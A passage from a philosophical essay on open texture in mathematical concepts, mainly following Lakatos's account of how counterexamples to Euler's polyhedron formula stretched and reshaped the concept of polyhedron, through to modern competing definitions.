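A concept can also be closed even if its description is incomplete. A group, for example, is a collection with an operation that satisfies a few axioms. These axioms do not settle whether xy always equals yx, because it does in some groups and not in others. But someone who knows that an object satisfies the axioms will not have to stop calling it a group after learning more about it. As Zayton points out, adding premises never invalidates a proof in classical logic, even if the original description was incomplete. Shapiro and Roberts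 (2021), in *Open Texture and Mathematics*, link the resistance of mathematics to open texture with proof and rigour, which seems more promising than linking it with complete description.

### Unprovable statements

A statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as G, is not an example of open texture. Open texture concerns whether a concept applies to an object, whereas G is a statement about all numbers. For each particular number, a calculation settles whether it is the code of a proof of G. A calculation also settles whether a given number is a sum of two primes, the concept used in Goldbach's conjecture, so neither concept has an undecided case.

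A more difficult example involves a single object, a program that searches through all the proofs from Peano's first-order axioms and stops if it finds a proof that 1 = 2. Gödel also showed that if the axioms are consistent, one cannot prove from them that they are. So one cannot prove from them that the concept "program that never stops" applies to this program. Nor can one prove that the program stops, if the axioms are true.

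This still seems different from the case of the giant cat, where people could decide either way without making a mistake. If the axioms are consistent, it would be false to say that the program stops at some step of its search. People could add that claim to the axioms without contradiction, but in every model of the new axioms the number of the step at which the program stops would be one of the extra objects. Ben-Yami distinguishes what the use of a word has determined from what people know. Here, the meaning of "never stops" determines the answer, whether or not anyone can prove it.

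A philosopher who thinks that mathematical truth consists in proof would reject this reply. In 1929 Wittgenstein held that only a proof gives a mathematical statement its meaning. Waismann later objected that mathematicians who have an opinion about Goldbach's conjecture are not talking nonsense. Schroeder and Tomany agree with Waismann but defend Wittgenstein's more careful view from the 1940s. On their account, without a proof, people understand the conjecture only as an empirical prediction about the even numbers they will ever check. Even if this is correct, only the general statement would be unsettled, and we would have no reason to doubt that "sum of two primes" applies to 100.

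A better argument for open texture here concerns the concept of natural number itself. The first-order axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and also of models with extra objects. If people's use of "natural number" amounted to accepting those axioms, it would leave open whether the extra objects are natural numbers. The obvious answer is that people mean the numbers they can reach by counting in finitely many steps, and the second-order axioms express this. But those axioms exclude the extra objects only if "any collection" really covers all collections, and Zayton notes notorious philosophical difficulties about how anyone grasps this. Whether "natural number" is closed may therefore depend on whether the concept of a set is. However, Waismann's examples were supposed to make people hesitate, and few mathematicians would hesitate over the extra objects.

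In geometry, an unprovable statement does accompany open texture. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that, through a point not on a given line, there is exactly one line that never meets the given one. Nobody can prove it from his other axioms, because they are also true in the curved geometry that János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed in the 1820s, where there are many such lines. Mathematicians kept both geometries and began to specify which one they meant. But they treat the models in which G is false as models of something other than the natural numbers. Both statements are unprovable, so unprovability cannot be what makes a concept open-textured. The difference is that earlier use had picked out one structure as the natural numbers, whereas the word "line" turned out to suit more than one kind of space.

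## Euler's formula and the stretching of the concept of polyhedron

Mathematicians had more trouble with the word "polyhedron" than with "line". For much of the nineteenth century, they disagreed about which solids counted as polyhedra while trying to prove Euler's formula for all of them.

Euler's formula is the theorem that V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of vertices (corners) of a polyhedron, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a square-based pyramid, 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

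Leonhard Euler noticed the relation in 1750 while trying to classify polyhedra. Counting faces does not classify polyhedra the way counting sides classifies polygons, since a cube and a pyramid on a five-sided base both have six faces. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the first of the four articles behind the book, traces Euler's success to his decision to count vertices and edges as well. René Descartes had come close more than a century earlier. He knew that the faces of a polyhedron have 2F + 2V − 4 angles in total, and that there are twice as many of these angles as edges. Together these give 2E = 2F + 2V − 4, which is equivalent to Euler's formula, but Descartes never combined them. Lakatos thinks this was because Descartes still thought in terms of angles and faces.

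Euler at first had no strict proof and relied on the many cases he had checked. He proposed a proof a year later, and other proofs followed. The dialogue centres on the one Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave in 1811.

### Cauchy's proof on a cube

The teacher in the dialogue asks the class to imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and has a surface of thin rubber.

The first step is to cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. A cube without its bottom face becomes a small square inside a large one, with four lines joining their corners. This network has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. Stretching changes lengths and angles but not these numbers. Restoring the missing face adds 1, so if the flat network gives 1, the original polyhedron gives 2.

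The second step is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F does not change. The cube's network needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.

The third step is to remove the triangles one at a time, working from the outside. Removing a triangle with one edge on the outside takes away an edge and a face. Removing a triangle with two edges on the outside takes away both edges, the vertex between them and a face. The sum stays the same either way. Suppose each diagonal between the two squares runs from a corner of the large square to the next corner of the small one. Four triangles each have a side of the large square as an edge, and removing them leaves 8 − 13 + 6 = 1. Removing the four corners of the large square, each with its remaining triangle, leaves 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. Only the small square and its diagonal remain. Removing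 one more triangle leaves a single triangle, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

If these steps work for every polyhedron, they always end with one triangle, and the formula holds. The students doubt each step in turn. One of them takes a triangle out of the middle of the network. This removes a face but no edge or vertex, so the sum drops to 8 − 17 + 9 = 0. The example refutes a step of the proof but not the theorem, since the cube still satisfies the formula. Lakatos calls such a counterexample local, and one that refutes the theorem itself global.

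The teacher tries to repair the step by allowing only boundary triangles to be removed, but the step can still fail. A boundary triangle may touch one neighbour along an edge and another only at the opposite corner. Removing it then takes away two edges and no vertex. The student finds an order of removal in which this happens at the eighth triangle, leaving two separate triangles with a sum of 6 − 6 + 2 = 2. The proof therefore also needs the claim that some order of removal always avoids this. Cauchy took this for granted, and Lakatos credits the first proof of it to H. Reichardt, in 1941.

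### The counterexamples

The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published several global counterexamples in 1812–13. He got the idea for one from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals had another crystal inside them. A cube with a cubic cavity has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as a cube, so V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The first step of the proof fails for this solid because removing a face from either surface leaves the other closed, and a closed surface cannot be flattened.

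Lhuilier's second counterexample is a square picture frame with a diagonal joint at each corner. The front and back each have 8 vertices and 12 edges, and another 8 edges join the two. The front, the back, the outside and the inside of the opening have four faces each. The sum is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The frame also breaks the first step, because a rubber picture frame inflates into a ring, not a ball. Removing one face doesn't get rid of the opening, so the rest will not lie flat.

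His third, which Lakatos calls the crested cube, is a cube with a smaller cube in the middle of its top face. The bottom of the small cube is no longer a face, and the top of the large one has become a square ring. That gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The rubber surface does flatten after a face is removed, so the first step works. The second step fails, because a line drawn across the ring from its inner to outer border adds an edge without dividing the face in two.

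Johann Hessel added another counterexample in 1832, two tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) that share an edge. Together they have 6 vertices, 11 edges and 8 faces, so the sum is 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, not 2. The first step of Cauchy's proof, removing a face and stretching the rest flat, fails because it opens only one of the tetrahedra. The other stays closed and can't be stretched flat without being cut.

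Johannes Kepler described the oldest counterexample, now called the small stellated dodecahedron, in 1619. Louis Poinsot, who rediscovered it in 1809, pointed out that Euler's formula does not apply to it. It looks like a ball covered with twelve spikes, but Kepler saw it as a solid with twelve faces, each a five-pointed star that passes through other stars. With the faces counted this way, the sum V − E + F is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. The first step of the proof fails again, because the surface would not inflate into a ball even if the rubber stars could slip through one another.

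Finally, one of the students proposes an ordinary cylinder. It has three faces (the top, the bottom and the curved jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so the sum is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Without its top, it flattens into a disc surrounded by a ring. But the second step is impossible, because a diagonal joins two vertices and the cylinder has none.

### Rejecting the theorem or the counterexample

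One student says that a single counterexample is reason enough for the class to forget both the formula and the proof. Lakatos calls this the method of surrender, and he names no mathematician who followed it. If the frame is a polyhedron, the student is right that the formula does not hold for all polyhedra. But giving up the proof also discards the best explanation of why so many other solids satisfy the formula.

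Monster-barring, which rejects a counterexample by ruling that the object does not fall under the concept, was more popular. Its most persistent practitioner was Ernest de Jonquières, who wrote in 1890 that after Cauchy's proof the formula had become "absolutely indubitable". He rejected the hollow cube as two polyhedra because a point cannot move continuously over its whole surface. He rejected the frame because every plane through a point in its opening cuts it in two separate polygons, whereas he thought that through any point of an ordinary polyhedron at least one plane cuts the solid in a single polygon. Lakatos suspects that this condition also excludes some dented solids that satisfy the formula.

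Other mathematicians also excluded counterexamples to the formula. August Möbius's 1865 definition excludes the joined tetrahedra because it requires exactly two faces to meet at each edge, and four meet at the shared one. Ludwig Schläfli accepted star-shaped solids in general but refused to count the small stellated dodecahedron as a genuine polyhedron because it does not satisfy the formula. Richard Baltzer suggested finding a special name for the "non-genuine" polyhedra that violate it. As a student in the dialogue remarks, a definition that admits only solids satisfying the formula would end the dispute and leave nothing to investigate.

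The argument about stars soon turned on the definition of a polygon. If the edges of a polygon may meet only at its vertices, a five-pointed star is not a polygon. A student replies that lifting the edges slightly out of the plane would remove the crossings. Poinsot argued instead that the equation for the side of a regular seven-sided figure inside a circle also gives the sides of the seven-pointed stars, so algebra provides no reason to separate them. Both arguments make the wider concept attractive, but neither shows that people had been using it all along.

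The teacher fairly objects that monster-barring adds each new clause only after a counterexample appears, and only to exclude it. But in the last of the four articles a student, Pi, argues that the class has misjudged who was changing the concept. When Euler proposed the formula, "polyhedron" covered convex solids, which have no dents or holes, and some slightly dented ones. The formula was true of all of these. In 1794 Adrien-Marie Legendre defined a polyhedron as any solid bounded by plane faces. His wording also covered frames and hollow cubes, which he did not have in mind, and the critics relied on it. Pi concludes that the critics had widened the concept, while de Jonquières and the others were clumsily trying to say what it had been. Lakatos calls this kind of widening concept-stretching.

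Lakatos admits in a footnote that Pi's statement is historically false, because Kepler had described star-shaped solids more than a century before Euler, although mathematicians had forgotten them. Lakatos intended the dialogue as a "distilled" history and put the actual history in the footnotes. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, thinks the dialogue's events are ordered mainly to teach the methods from the simplest to the most complex. The footnotes are therefore better evidence than the plot for how mathematicians behaved. They support the claim that the wider use of "polyhedron" came later, but they don't settle whether the older use excluded the frame or left it undecided, which matters for the comparison with Waismann.

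### Restricting the theorem or recounting the solid

A mathematician can accept the awkward solids as polyhedra and restrict the theorem instead of the concept. Lakatos calls this exception-barring. Lhuilier did it by listing the exceptions: solids with cavities, tunnels, or ring-shaped faces. He and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, were confident that the list was complete, but twenty years later Hessel found that the joined tetrahedra were also exceptions.

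A more cautious version of the method restricts the theorem to a class that seems safe. Legendre defined polyhedra broadly but added a note in small print that he would consider only convex ones. This restriction is too severe, because pushing one corner of a cube far enough inwards makes it non-convex but leaves the sum at 2. Each of the three faces at that corner folds into two triangles, which adds three edges and three faces, so the sum is 8 − 15 + 9 = 2. The restriction may also not be severe enough, since a cylinder is convex. The teacher's main objection is that convexity has nothing to do with the proof, so someone who restricts the theorem to convex polyhedra still doesn't know why the formula fails for the frame.

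Monster-adjustment keeps both the theorem and the solid but describes the solid differently. De Jonquières took this approach to the small stellated dodecahedron. The five triangular points of each star-shaped face are visible from outside, while the pentagon in the middle is hidden inside the solid, so he counted 12 × 5 = 60 triangular faces. The solid then has 32 vertices (12 at the tips of the spikes and 20 where spikes meet at the base) and 90 edges (60 along the sides of the spikes and 30 at their bases), which gives V − E + F = 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Poinsot seems to have later adopted the same view. In 1809 he had presented star-shaped solids as exceptions, but in 1858 he wrote that the formula was true of every polyhedron, including them, and began by reducing all polyhedra to ones with triangular faces.

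Ring-shaped faces can be adjusted too, as Ludwig Matthiessen showed in 1863. He claimed that the crested cube has two hidden edges across the ring, which divide it into two ordinary faces, so that 16 − 26 + 12 = 2. De Jonquières divided the ring into triangles, which takes eight lines and gives 16 − 32 + 18 = 2. They disagreed about how many edges the solid "really" had but got the same sum, which suggests that they were counting with that sum in mind.

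A student asks why only the description that suits the theorem should be correct. The surface of the spiky solid does consist of 60 triangles, but Kepler had a good reason to see its faces as stars, because each group of five triangles lies in one plane around a hidden pentagon. If both descriptions are acceptable, the solid is still a counterexample when its faces are counted as stars.

### Using the proof to find the conditions

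The teacher prefers a method that Lakatos calls lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and making that step a condition of the theorem. The frame breaks the first step, so the teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if one can stretch it flat after removing a face, and restricts the formula to simple polyhedra. This condition excludes the frame, the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the star-faced solid, but keeps the dented cube, which the restriction to convex solids had needlessly excluded.

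The crested cube is simple but breaks the second step of the proof. One student suggests requiring all faces to be triangles, but this would exclude the ordinary cube, for which the proof works. The proof works only if every diagonal divides its face in two, and the teacher calls a face with this property simply connected. The improved theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected.

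The cylinder then causes a new difficulty. It is simple, and a student argues that its faces are also simply connected. Since they have no diagonals, it is true that every diagonal divides the face, just as it is true that every unicorn in a room is asleep. Another student protests that everyone had understood that there must be at least one diagonal. The first replies that nobody had thought about it until the cylinder came up. The method is to state the hidden condition and add it to the theorem.

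A condition added to exclude the cylinder should be connected with the proof. "The polyhedron has at least 17 edges" would exclude the cylinder, but it has no such connection and would exclude the cube too. The students also have to decide when to stop adding conditions, because the proof relies on countless other assumptions, including facts of arithmetic. They agree to leave out those that seem trivially true, although the cylinder has just refuted one of these. The theorems can become very long, and mathematicians usually move the conditions into definitions. The definition of an ordinary polyhedron in the 1962 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* took up 45 lines.

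Lakatos suggests that the first person to state the rule behind lemma-incorporation was Philipp Seidel, in 1847, while working on a different problem. Currie describes the case. Cauchy had claimed to prove that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite value at every point, their sum is also continuous. Niels Henrik Abel pointed to the series

sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

The sum of Abel's series is φ/2 for every φ between −π and π. At π every term is zero, so the sum drops from almost π/2 to 0. Abel responded by restricting theorems of this kind to power series, which are sums of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on. This was safe but excluded many functions for which the theorem holds. Seidel found the condition that Cauchy's proof needed, which mathematicians now call uniform convergence. It requires that, for any given accuracy, some fixed number of terms is enough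 at every point. Abel's series does not meet this condition, because it needs more terms the closer φ is to π.

### Concepts that come from proofs

Before Cauchy's proof, nobody had a reason to classify solids by whether they could be stretched flat after a face was removed. "Simple polyhedron" is a proof-generated concept, defined by a condition that a proof turned out to need. It is narrower than "polyhedron" in one respect, since it excludes the frame.

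But in another respect Cauchy's proof covers much more. On a globe with a political map, the countries can be counted as faces, the borders as edges, and the points where three or more countries meet as vertices. Nobody in Euler's time would have called this a polyhedron, because its faces are curved. Yet Cauchy's proof works for it unchanged, as long as no country surrounds another. Italy, for example, surrounds San Marino and is therefore a ring-shaped face. Cauchy did not notice that his proof applied to curved surfaces, because he imagined the surface as rigid. August Crelle extended the proof to bent faces in the 1820s but kept the edges straight, and in the 1860s Arthur Cayley, Johann Listing and Camille Jordan each allowed curved edges.

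Different proofs of Euler's formula lead to different concepts of polyhedron. Legendre's proof projects the polyhedron from a point inside it onto a surrounding sphere, so it needs a point from which no two faces overlap. Gergonne's proof needs a face through which, if it were transparent, one could see the inside of all the other faces. A deeply dented solid may have no such point or face, yet still be stretchable into a flat sheet once a face is removed. Lakatos therefore counts three theorems about three classes of objects, whereas nineteenth-century mathematicians usually described these as several proofs of the same theorem.

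Pi concludes that the old concept has vanished and that the theorems are no longer about polyhedra. Another student thinks the concept has improved and may keep its name. Schlimm remarks that a historian could describe the change in "prime" either way, and the same seems to be true here. More importantly, the proof gave mathematicians a reason for drawing the boundary where they did, while they had no comparable reason for de Jonquières's rule about planes.

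Cauchy's concept did not explain every case. Another of Kepler's star-faced solids, the great stellated dodecahedron, has 20 vertices, 30 edges and 12 faces, and 20 − 30 + 12 = 2. A picture frame without the diagonal joints also satisfies the formula, although it violates both of the teacher's conditions. Its front and back are each a single ring-shaped face, so it has 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

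### Counting holes

A student suggests that the class has been asking too narrow a question. The original problem was to find the relation between V, E and F for any polyhedron, and 2 was the value of V − E + F for the first ones people happened to examine.

Take two cubes, which together give 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and glue a face of one to a face of the other. The two glued faces disappear into the inside, and four vertices and four edges merge with four others. The result is 12 − 20 + 10 = 2. In general, gluing two faces together lowers the sum by 2, because the vertices and edges that disappear are equal in number and cancel out. Now take two U-shaped blocks, each with a sum of 2, and glue them together at both ends to make a frame. Four faces disappear, and the sum is 4 − 4 = 0. Every further handle that one glues on at both ends contributes 2 and loses 4. A polyhedron with h holes, built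 in this way, therefore satisfies

V − E + F = 2 − 2h.

The frame and the small stellated dodecahedron, which has star-shaped faces, are now both examples of a more general theorem. As a surface, the dodecahedron has four holes, so its Euler characteristic is 2 − 2 × 4 = −6.

The word "hole" also needed a clearer meaning. Lhuilier had already found roughly this relation in 1812–13 by counting tunnels, though he could not prove the part about them. Listing objected in 1861 that the number of tunnels is sometimes unclear, since a tunnel that forks inside the solid and comes out in three places could be counted as one or two. Reinhold Hoppe's proof of 1879 suggests treating the solid as if it were made of clay and counting how many times one can cut right through it without its falling apart. One can cut a picture frame once, which turns it into a bent bar. The solid with the forked tunnel allows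 two cuts, so h is 2. Mathematicians sometimes kept the word "tunnel" for this number, but they now took its meaning from the proof.

One can extend the formula to ring-shaped faces and cavities. Each ring-shaped face with one gap in it adds 1 to the sum, which gives 2 + 1 = 3 for the crested cube and 0 + 2 = 2 for the frame with two ring-shaped faces. A cavity has its own surface, and adding the sums for the two surfaces gives 2 + 2 = 4 for the hollow cube. J. C. Becker published a general formula of this type in 1869 and announced that he had brought the subject to a conclusion. He then learned that Lhuilier had known the result more than fifty years before.

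Some of the students find these last extensions trivial, since one could draw the missing lines across the rings. Currie asks when mathematicians should stop stretching a concept. Someone could, after all, call continuous functions polyhedra and invent faces and edges for them. He suggests that stretching is worthwhile when it leads to interesting new conjectures, and concedes that this is "hardly a satisfactory answer". A better general rule is hard to find, but this one does distinguish the cases here. Accepting the frame as a polyhedron led to the formula with h, whereas accepting the joined tetrahedra led to little more than an extra term.

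### Poincaré's algebra

In the 1890s Henri Poincaré developed a treatment of polyhedra that uses only lists of the vertices, edges and faces, with a record of which vertices are the ends of each edge and which edges belong to each face, so it does not depend on stretching or cutting. The version below is a later simplification that ignores the directions Poincaré assigned to edges and faces.

The boundary of a collection of edges consists of the vertices where an odd number of those edges end. The boundary of a single edge is its two ends. The four edges around a face of a cube have no boundary, because two of them end at each vertex of the face. A collection of edges without a boundary is called closed. Similarly, the boundary of a collection of faces consists of the edges that belong to an odd number of those faces, and it is always closed.

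A cube has 32 closed collections of edges. Each of its 12 edges is either in a collection or not, so there are 2¹² collections in all. Their boundaries are the sets with an even number of vertices, and there are 2⁷ of these. Two collections with the same boundary differ by a closed one, so each boundary belongs to as many collections as there are closed ones. The number of closed collections is therefore 2¹² / 2⁷ = 2⁵ = 32.

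There are also 2⁶ collections of faces. Every edge belongs to two faces, so each collection has the same boundary as the collection of the remaining faces. No other collection has that boundary. This gives 2⁶ / 2 = 32 boundaries, and every closed collection of edges on the cube is one of them.

The general proof works in the opposite direction. It assumes that edges connect all the vertices, that every closed collection of edges is the boundary of some faces, and that only the empty collection of faces and the whole surface have no boundary. Counting as before, there are 2^(E − V + 1) closed collections of edges and 2^(F − 1) boundaries. These are the same collections, so E − V + 1 = F − 1, which gives V − E + F = 2.

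Each counterexample with vertices violates one or more of these assumptions. On the frame there are 2¹⁷ closed collections of edges but only 2¹⁵ boundaries. The exponents differ by 2 because two independent loops are not the boundary of any faces, one that runs around the opening and one that runs around the bar of the frame. In general,

V − E + F = p − q + r,

where p is the number of separate pieces that the vertices and edges form, q is the number of independent loops that bound no faces, and r is the number of independent closed surfaces.

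| Solid | V − E + F | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cube with a cubic cavity | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cube with a smaller cube on one face | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

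The treatment also explains why the two star-faced solids behave differently. The lists do not depend on whether faces cross in space. The vertices, edges and faces of the great stellated dodecahedron fit together exactly as they do in an ordinary dodecahedron, which has twelve pentagonal faces, so the sum must be 2. The small stellated dodecahedron has no such counterpart.

The cylinder remains awkward. A mechanical count gives q = 0, r = 1 and p = 0, because there are no vertices to form a piece, and the sum is indeed 1. But topologists, who study the properties of shapes that survive stretching, usually require every edge to have ends and every face to be a stretched disc. Putting a vertex on each circle and drawing a line between them down the curved side meets this requirement and gives 2 − 3 + 3 = 2. This resembles Matthiessen's hidden edges. Topologists use their rule because the sum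 then depends only on the surface, not on how someone has divided it up, so a cylinder and a cube, which both inflate into a ball, have the same sum.

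## What the polyhedron case shows about open texture

When Lhuilier presented the picture frame as a counterexample to Euler's formula, the word "polyhedron" had open texture only if nothing mathematicians had said or done settled whether it applied to the frame. If the word already applied, the formula had always been false, and de Jonquières later narrowed the concept to protect it. If the word already excluded the frame, the frame was not a counterexample until Lhuilier widened the concept.

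In Lakatos's dialogue, the students Alpha and Pi argue for the first two possibilities. Alpha thinks that the defenders of the formula kept its wording but made "surreptitious changes in the meaning of the terms". Pi thinks that the critics changed the concept, and that in the original language "all polyhedra satisfy the formula" and "the frame does not satisfy it" are consistent. Pi also says that all interesting refutations depend on such a change. Lakatos seems to have sympathized with Pi, since he headed this part of the book "Refutation by concept-stretching". But Alpha and Pi both assume that the original language had a rule about the frame.

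Euler's writings give each of them some support. Abrams and Elkind (2019), in *Word choice in mathematical practice*, quote his statement of the formula, which is about "every solid enclosed by plane faces". Taken literally, this includes the frame. His proof, however, slices off one corner after another until only a triangular pyramid remains, and some historians think he tacitly assumed that the solid was convex.

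### The frame as an undecided case

Shapiro thinks that earlier use of "polyhedron" left undecided whether the frame was one. Euclid defined a solid as "that which has length, breadth, and depth", but never used the definition in his mathematics. Everyone would have agreed that a polyhedron must be enclosed by plane polygons, but nobody had said what else it needed. Mathematicians worked with a family of similar solids and proved a great deal about them without a rule for every case. When the frame and the other awkward solids threatened Euler's formula, mathematicians had to decide whether to call them polyhedra, and they reached different decisions. Tanswell (2017) defines open texture and also draws on Lakatos to argue that Waismann's notion applies to mathematics.

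The best argument for this reading is that the two sides did not disagree about any fact about the frame. Lhuilier and de Jonquières could have counted the same vertices, edges and faces and agreed that the sum was 0. They could not have settled whether the frame was a polyhedron by further proof or measurement, just as nobody could work out what to call Waismann's gigantic cat by examining it.

Zayton contrasts such cases with ordinary counterexamples that people have overlooked. Euclid's *Elements* ends with a claim that faces both kinds, namely that only five solids can be constructed from "equilateral and equiangular figures equal to one another". Two equal regular tetrahedra glued together along a face form a solid enclosed by six equal equilateral triangles, so the claim is false as Euclid worded it. He left out the condition that the same arrangement of faces must surround every corner.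 Kepler's star-faced solids, by contrast, are exceptions only if one decides that a five-pointed star counts as an equilateral and equiangular figure.

Zayton adds that mathematicians are not entirely free when they make such a decision. They can ask whether the new object shares the important features of the old ones, whether it fits a definition already in use, and whether admitting it would upset other proofs.

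Earlier use gave reasons to accept the frame as a polyhedron and reasons to reject it, and neither set seems to have been sufficient. Euler's wording and Legendre's definition both cover the frame, so one could argue that its status was already decided and that de Jonquières simply disliked the result. But a definition is only part of how people use a word, and Legendre himself went on to consider only convex solids. When a definition includes something very different from the examples it was supposed to summarize, people can reasonably correct either the definition or their idea of the examples. The frame is a less clear case of open texture than the giant cat, since no dictionary definition of "cat" mentions giants.

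### Finding out what a polyhedron is

A realist would say that the concept was determinate all along. Philosophers associate this view with Kurt Gödel, who thought that mathematicians have something like perception of concepts, which can be unclear at first and become clear later. In a charitable history that Schlimm describes, Euclid had the modern concept of a prime number but chose the wrong defining condition, because his condition and the modern one pick out the same whole numbers. Similarly, Euler could have had in mind the solids whose surfaces inflate into a ball, and described them as solids with plane faces because the ones he examined had both properties.

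The realist can point out that this class turned out to matter for reasons other than Euler's formula. According to *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a blog post, the label "Eulerian" picked out a class worth demarcating, the polyhedra that are topologically spheres. The mathematicians Peter Hilton and Jean Pedersen argued in 1994 that topology had explained Euler's original result, because the surface of every convex solid is a sphere and the sum depends only on the surface. Mathematicians who took different routes, such as Hoppe with his cuts through clay and Poincaré with his lists, also arrived at the same number for the same surface. It is hard to believe that arbitrary decisions would produce such agreement.

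But this agreement about surfaces and their numbers doesn't show what the word "polyhedron" meant in 1750. Mathematicians now know that the frame's surface is a ring and why its sum is 0, but that doesn't settle whether the frame is a polyhedron. Topologists generally say that it is, so the concept they now use isn't the one that the realist attributes to Euler. He could equally have been thinking of convex solids or of all solids with a single closed surface. Both concepts include cubes, prisms and pyramids, and nothing in his practice seems to show which one he had in mind. Schlimm remarks that histories like this usually take the "right" concept to be the currently accepted one, but there is no single accepted concept of a polyhedron.

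### One word and several concepts

On the Fregean view, concepts never change, so only the use of the word "polyhedron" changed, as with "prime". There would be three concepts, one for convex solids, one for solids with sphere-like surfaces and one for solids enclosed by plane faces, and each would always have had the same extension.

This reading explains why nobody had to give up a correct theorem. Legendre's result about convex solids is still true, and so is the theorem that Lakatos's teacher obtains for simple polyhedra. Branko Grünbaum (2003), in *Are your polyhedra the same as my polyhedra?*, took a similar view of the classification of regular polyhedra, the solids whose faces and corners are all alike. Mathematicians have several times declared the list of regular polyhedra complete, and others have then added to it. Grünbaum thought all of these results were valid, but that the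 meaning of "polyhedron" had changed.

It is hard to say which concept "polyhedron" expressed before anyone had drawn the distinctions. Frege required a concept to have a sharp boundary. If the word expressed one of the sharp concepts in 1750, something must have determined which one. If nothing did, then by Frege's standard the word did not yet express a concept. The first option leads back to the realist's problem, and the second concedes most of what Shapiro claims.

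The Fregean view is more convincing about what happens inside a proof. Schlimm discusses the mathematician Moritz Pasch's distinction between a "rigid" part of mathematics, in which people make deductions, and a "pliable" part, which includes the discussions before and between them. Deduction requires fixed concepts, but mathematicians can change them between one proof and the next. So Cauchy's proof and Gergonne's proof can each be about a fixed class of solids, even if the word "polyhedron" had no fixed meaning in the discussion that connected them.

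Writing about the word "time" in 1951, Waismann complained that sameness of meaning is "too blurred an expression". His complaint applies to polyhedra too, and Shapiro extends it to whether the later definitions correctly captured the earlier notion. But we can still ask whether earlier use determined that the frame is or isn't a polyhedron, because that question is about particular definitions, proofs and examples. The evidence favours Shapiro, though Euler's wording gives Alpha a reasonable case.

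### Whether "polyhedron" is closed today

Shapiro says that "polyhedron" eventually received a rigorous definition that at least appears to leave no open texture. Grünbaum, however, complained in *Polyhedra with hollow faces* that mathematicians had committed an "Original Sin" by listing the "regular polyhedra" without first defining polyhedra. He found this in the work of Euclid, Kepler, Poinsot and many others, and in his own. The complaint does not apply to convex polyhedra, which mathematicians have defined precisely.

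Abrams and Elkind compare several modern definitions. In his 1967 book, Grünbaum defines a convex polytope as a compact convex set with finitely many extreme points. "Polytope" is the general term for such figures in any number of dimensions, and "compact" means the set is bounded and includes its boundary. An extreme point is one that does not lie between two other points of the set, so a cube has eight. A cylinder has infinitely many, because every point on its two circular edges is extreme.

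The geometer H. S. M. Coxeter defined "polyhedron" in two ways in *Regular Polytopes*. In the preface, a polyhedron is a figure bounded by portions of planes. In the first chapter, it is a finite, connected set of plane polygons in which every side belongs to exactly two polygons and the polygons around each vertex form a single circuit. Abrams and Elkind find that he uses whichever definition suits the problem, without saying that he is switching.

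In 1994 Grünbaum and Geoffrey Shephard proposed a much wider concept, the polyhedral set, which is made of finitely many convex pieces that do not overlap: points, line segments without their ends, polygons without their edges, and solids without their surfaces. The pieces may extend to infinity. Applying these definitions to the solids from the dialogue gives the following results.

| Solid | Convex polytope | Coxeter's set of polygons | Polyhedral set |
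|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | yes | yes | yes |
| Cube with a cubic cavity | no | no, its two surfaces are not connected | yes |
| Picture frame with jointed corners | no | yes | yes |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | no | no, four polygons meet at one edge | yes |
| Cube with a smaller cube on one face | no | only with lines drawn across the ring | yes |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | no | only if faces may cross | yes, but with triangles as faces |
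| Cylinder | no | no | no |

The definitions agree only about the cube and the cylinder.

Grünbaum and Shephard generalized V − E + F by counting 1 for each point, −1 for each segment, 1 for each polygon and −1 for each solid piece. A ring-shaped face is not convex, so one has to cut it up first. Four lines from the corners of its inner square to those of its outer square divide it into four polygons, and subtracting the lines from the polygons gives 4 − 4 = 0. The surface of the crested cube has 16 vertices, 24 edges, 10 ordinary faces and one ring, so its sum is 16 − 24 + 10 + 0 = 2, whereas the plain count in the dialogue gave 3.

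Hilton and Pedersen objected to this approach later the same year. They required every face to be a polygonal region that one can deform into a disc, which rules out faces with holes. If faces may have holes, they argued, one might as well treat an entire surface as one face and get a sum of 1 every time. They also thought that scratching a few extra lines on a surface should never change an important quantity. Grünbaum and Shephard replied that it was dogmatic to exclude such faces, and that Euler would have been more comfortable with their approach. Abrams and Elkind observe that both pairs appealed to Euler without quoting him, and that they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed only about what to call a polyhedron and what Euler had meant.

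This dispute resembles the one between de Jonquières and the critics of Euler's formula, except that each side now has an exact definition. A mathematician who hears "polyhedron" today may have to ask which definition is meant. This is closer to ambiguity than to open texture, because each definition settles whether the frame is a polyhedron. But no rule determines what a new definition must include. In *Graphs of polyhedra; polyhedra as graphs* (2007), Grünbaum proposed another foundation for non-convex polyhedra, based on networks of vertices and edges, to remove the "vagueness and inconsistency" he found in much of the literature. In March 2026, Antonio Montero was still using Grünbaum's earlier question, "Are your polyhedra the same as my polyhedra?", as a lecture title. "Convex polyhedron" therefore seems to be closed, at least in ordinary space, while "polyhedron" on its own isn't.

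### Whether the case is typical

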